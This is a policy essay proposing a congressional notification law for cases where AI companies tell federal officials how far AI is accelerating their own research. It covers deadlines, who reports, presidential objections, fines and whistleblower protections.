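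Researchers are still working out what to measure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warned that the available data come mainly from capability tests, which may not reflect how far companies have automated their work. Their proposed measures include how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that companies report the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and how fast their algorithms become more efficient.

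Congress would learn a lot from these measurements, but they don't supply a threshold. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that nobody has settled what value would show too much risk. Anthropic has published several such figures without proposing a level at which it would limit its own automation. If Congress picked a number now, companies would have good reason to choose whichever measurement kept them below it.

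A capability test avoids some of these problems, because outsiders can give every company's model the same research tasks. But a company may hardly use a model that passes, and thousands of copies of a weaker model may speed up research more. Someone would also have to write harder tests every few months as models improved. A law could single out companies for attention based on their test results, but those results are a poor guide to how fast a company's research is progressing.

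The simplest trigger is a briefing. If a company told any federal official how much AI was speeding up its research, the official would have to tell Congress. Nobody would have to agree on how to measure the speedup, and an inspector could use calendar entries, visitor logs and emails to check whether a meeting took place.

A company could avoid the duty by describing "strong progress" without giving a figure, or by telling a White House adviser over dinner. The law should therefore cover any statement about the pace of research, with or without a number, made to any federal official, including White House staff. A company that dislikes Congress could still avoid the duty by no longer briefing anyone, including the NSA, which would leave the country worse informed than before the law.

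The remedy is to also require every large developer to file regular reports, whether or not it has briefed anyone. A company would then gain very little by not telling the NSA. To define a large developer, Congress could use the AI Kill Switch Act's test for models, which is whether the computing power used to develop one would cost more than $100 million. That works better than a revenue test because it covers a company like Safe Superintelligence that has never released a model.

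### Who should report, and what they should say

If a law required both the agency and the company to report, congressional committees could compare the two accounts. The company knows the facts at first hand but can't see what the agency does with them. The agency knows whom it told and what it plans to do with the information, but if only agencies had to report, a reluctant director could decide that a conversation didn't qualify.

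The duty should also fall on every part of the executive branch. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on its bill, the chairman, Tom Cotton, and four other Republicans complained about American support for Israel after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. The defence secretary had told Congress about pauses in weapons shipments, but the director of national intelligence had not told it about any changes to intelligence support. Congress had required the defence secretary to give notice but had trusted the director to be open. The bill would require the director to give notice too.

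The best compromise on who receives the notice is probably the one described earlier: the full intelligence committees and their cleared staff, plus the chair and senior minority member of the commerce, armed services and appropriations committees in each chamber. Each of those 12 members should be able to bring at least one cleared aide, since few of them follow AI research closely. The president can restrict notice of covert actions to the Gang of Eight, but should not be able to do that here. There would be little reason to if the notice contained no training methods or intelligence sources.

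A deadline of "as soon as possible" would invite delay. Other bills are firmer. According to a summary, the *PATHS Act* would give the Department of Homeland Security 72 hours to tell Congress when it used a fast-track contract for AI (congress.wiki, 2025). The Senate intelligence bill gives agencies seven days to report certain waivers for banned AI models. A very short deadline leaves little time for detail, so it makes sense to require a brief notice quickly and a fuller one later. The deadline should run from the day of the meeting, not the day officials decide it mattered.

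The first notice need only state who met, when, what the company claimed and what the agency intends to do. The fuller report should explain how the company measured the speedup, what earlier period it used for comparison, how much computing power its AI systems use for research and how much of their work is done without human review. If the company changes its method, it should report figures from both methods for a year. The agency should list anything it promised the company or asked of it, such as a contract, a delay in releasing a model or confidentiality.

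### A model provision and its timeline

Suppose a law along these lines is in force, and on 1 March a company tells the NSA that its models have tripled the speed of its research. The NSA and the company would each send the committees a short notice by 8 March (day 7) and a fuller report by 31 March (day 30).

The director of national intelligence then has a month to review what the public will see. He can object to details that would help a foreign rival, but he can't stop the company from publishing a rough range. On 30 April, day 60, the company announces that AI has made its research two to five times faster, even if the review isn't finished.

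While research runs at three times its former pace, each day of delay hides three days of progress at the old pace. The table applies this to the model provision and to the reporting schedules in two of the pending bills, although those reports would not cover acceleration briefings:

| Step | Longest wait | Progress in that time, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Model provision: first notice | 7 days | 3 weeks |
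| Model provision: fuller report | 30 days | 3 months |
| Model provision: public range | 60 days | 6 months |
| Senate intelligence bill: next report on new uses of AI | 180 days | 18 months |
| Hawley's bill: first plan for Congress | 360 days | Almost 3 years |
| Senate intelligence bill: report on the NSA pilot, if due 90 days before it ends | 2 years and 9 months | More than 8 years |

Legislators can work with a delay of three weeks' progress. A delay of six months' progress is long for the public, but it gives the committees more than seven weeks to question the company and the NSA in private before anyone else is told.

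The public delay could shorten as research speeds up, from 90 days for a speedup of less than two to 60 days for two to five and 30 days for more than five. The delay would then hide six months' worth of progress whether the speedup was threefold or sixfold. A more precise rule, such as dividing 180 days by the speedup, would let anyone who knew the date of the briefing work out the exact speedup. With three broad ranges, the timing reveals only what the company is about to publish anyway.

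No schedule works well if research speeds up enough. If it were moving 60 times faster, almost five years' worth of progress would happen in 30 days, and Congress would have to act on the first notice. The speedup could also grow before the fuller report arrived, so the law should require another seven-day notice whenever the company's estimate moves into a higher range or rises by half.

Between briefings, the company would file a report every three months. If it never spoke to the NSA, the committees might not learn for three months that the pace of research had tripled, and by then the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in nine months. That delay is much worse than seven days, but far better than never being told.

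### Presidents who object

Presidents of both parties have claimed constitutional authority to decide who sees national security information. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court traced that authority to the president's role as commander in chief, but the case was about a shipyard worker denied a security clearance, not about Congress. The Court also wrote that judges are reluctant to interfere in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which is a good reason to write the duty to notify Congress in specific terms.

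The claim is even weaker against the company's half of the duty. Under the main executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The NSA can classify its notes of the meeting, but a company's own measurements of its research don't become classified just because an official hears them. The executive might try to change this by contract, for example by paying for the measurements, so Congress could state in the law that no contract removes the duty to report.

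A president might sign the law while announcing that parts of it don't bind him. In December 2013 President Obama signed a defence bill that required 30 days' notice to Congress before the transfer of any prisoner from Guantánamo Bay, but he said in a statement that the requirement could be unconstitutional in some circumstances. The following May his administration exchanged five prisoners for a captured American soldier without giving that notice. After the prisoners had gone, Congress's own auditors found that the Defense Department had broken the law, and the House passed a resolution condemning the exchange.

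Obama's officials argued that waiting would have endangered the soldier's life. Telling a committee how fast a company's research was moving probably wouldn't get anyone killed. The prisoner exchange also became public at once, so legislators knew that officials had ignored the law. The strongest reason to make the company report too is that if officials ignored a duty to report a secret briefing, Congress might never find out from them.

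### Too little information, or too much

Officials may worry that companies will tell them less once everything goes to Congress. The regular report addresses most of this worry about the pace of research, because companies have to disclose that anyway. But a company that resented the law might still say less about other subjects, such as a weakness in encryption that it had no legal duty to report. Keeping the law narrow would reduce this risk, since a company could discuss everything except the pace of its research without triggering a notice.

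A strict rule could also send the committees more notices than they can read. If six companies each spoke to an agency about their research once a week, it would produce 312 notices a year from the agencies and another 312 from the companies. Congress already struggles with old reporting requirements, and the Senate intelligence bill would repeal some that the committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative. The model provision would require a notice within seven days of a company's first briefing or any large change in its figures, while routine conversations would go into the next quarterly report. Six companies would then file 24 quarterly reports a year, which a small expert staff could read properly.

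### What would happen if nobody complied

Congress can withhold money from an agency that doesn't report. Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat, added an amendment to the House intelligence bill that would hold back part of the funding for the intelligence director's office until Congress received overdue reports on the 2024 and 2026 elections, according to CyberScoop. This method would also suit the quarterly reports on AI research, because a late report would be obvious. It would do little about a secret briefing Congress had never heard of. The agencies' accounts are also hard to follow. The House bill notes that only one intelligence agency has ever passed a financial audit without reservations, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*.

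Cutting an agency's budget wouldn't hurt a company, so the law would also need fines. Hawley's bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act sets a maximum of $2 million, or $20 million for violating its rules on emergency orders. At $1 million a day, a company that hid a threefold speedup for 60 days would owe $60 million, which some developers would barely notice. It would be better to set the fine as a share of the company's annual spending on computing.

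The executive branch enforces federal law, so a president who wanted a company to stay quiet could tell the attorney general not to take action against it. But criminal liability for false reports could outlast that administration. The federal law against false statements already covers documents that the law requires people to submit to Congress, and prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges. A company executive who signed a false report would have to consider whether a later attorney general might prosecute.

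Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from the inside, could compare the NSA's meeting records with the notices it had sent to Congress. The House bill would give the inspector general for the intelligence agencies the same law enforcement powers that inspectors general of cabinet departments have. Christopher Fox, who holds the post, told Congress that such an inspector could have been "the missing institutional safeguard in earlier eras of intelligence abuse". That may be optimistic, since agency leaders supported the worst programmes of the 1960s. A president can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025, and they have no authority to search the White House.

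If a required notice never reached Congress, people with direct knowledge of the failure would probably be the ones to reveal it. The Senate bill would help intelligence employees a little by requiring an inspector general to explain, within seven days, how an employee who plans to take a complaint to the intelligence committees can do so securely. *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, presents this as protecting whistleblowers' right to reach Congress promptly.

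Ron Wyden welcomed the seven-day rule but called the bill a "dramatic retreat" from oversight. The committee had dropped other whistleblower protections that its earlier bills contained, in some cases for five years running. His amendment to restore them failed nine votes to eight, with every Republican against it. He also wrote that the bill does nothing for whistleblowers who fear retaliation and so may not want the intelligence director or the CIA director to see the details of their complaints. An NSA analyst who knew that the director had suppressed a notice would have good reason to fear retaliation.

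Those protections are for people who work for the intelligence agencies, but the company's own researchers are the most likely to spot a false figure because they know how fast the work is going. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, but faster research may not count as one. A notification law should let any employee of a covered developer take evidence of a missing or false report directly to the committees, cancel any secrecy agreement that prevents this, and give employees the right to sue if the company punishes them for it. Employees should have to use secure channels and leave out training methods where they can, so that their disclosures don't reveal how the company sped up its research.

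Even a committee that receives a complaint may not look into it. In May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee's majority refused to consider two amendments about secret activities that troubled Wyden, which he had proposed to the classified part of the bill. The chairman ruled that Wyden had missed a deadline. Wyden said he had submitted the amendments five days before the meeting and could not remember such a refusal in more than 25 years on the committee. A notification law could address this by requiring that every notice go to both parties at the same time, and by letting the senior minority member of either intelligence committee order, without a vote, an inspector general to check the NSA's records.
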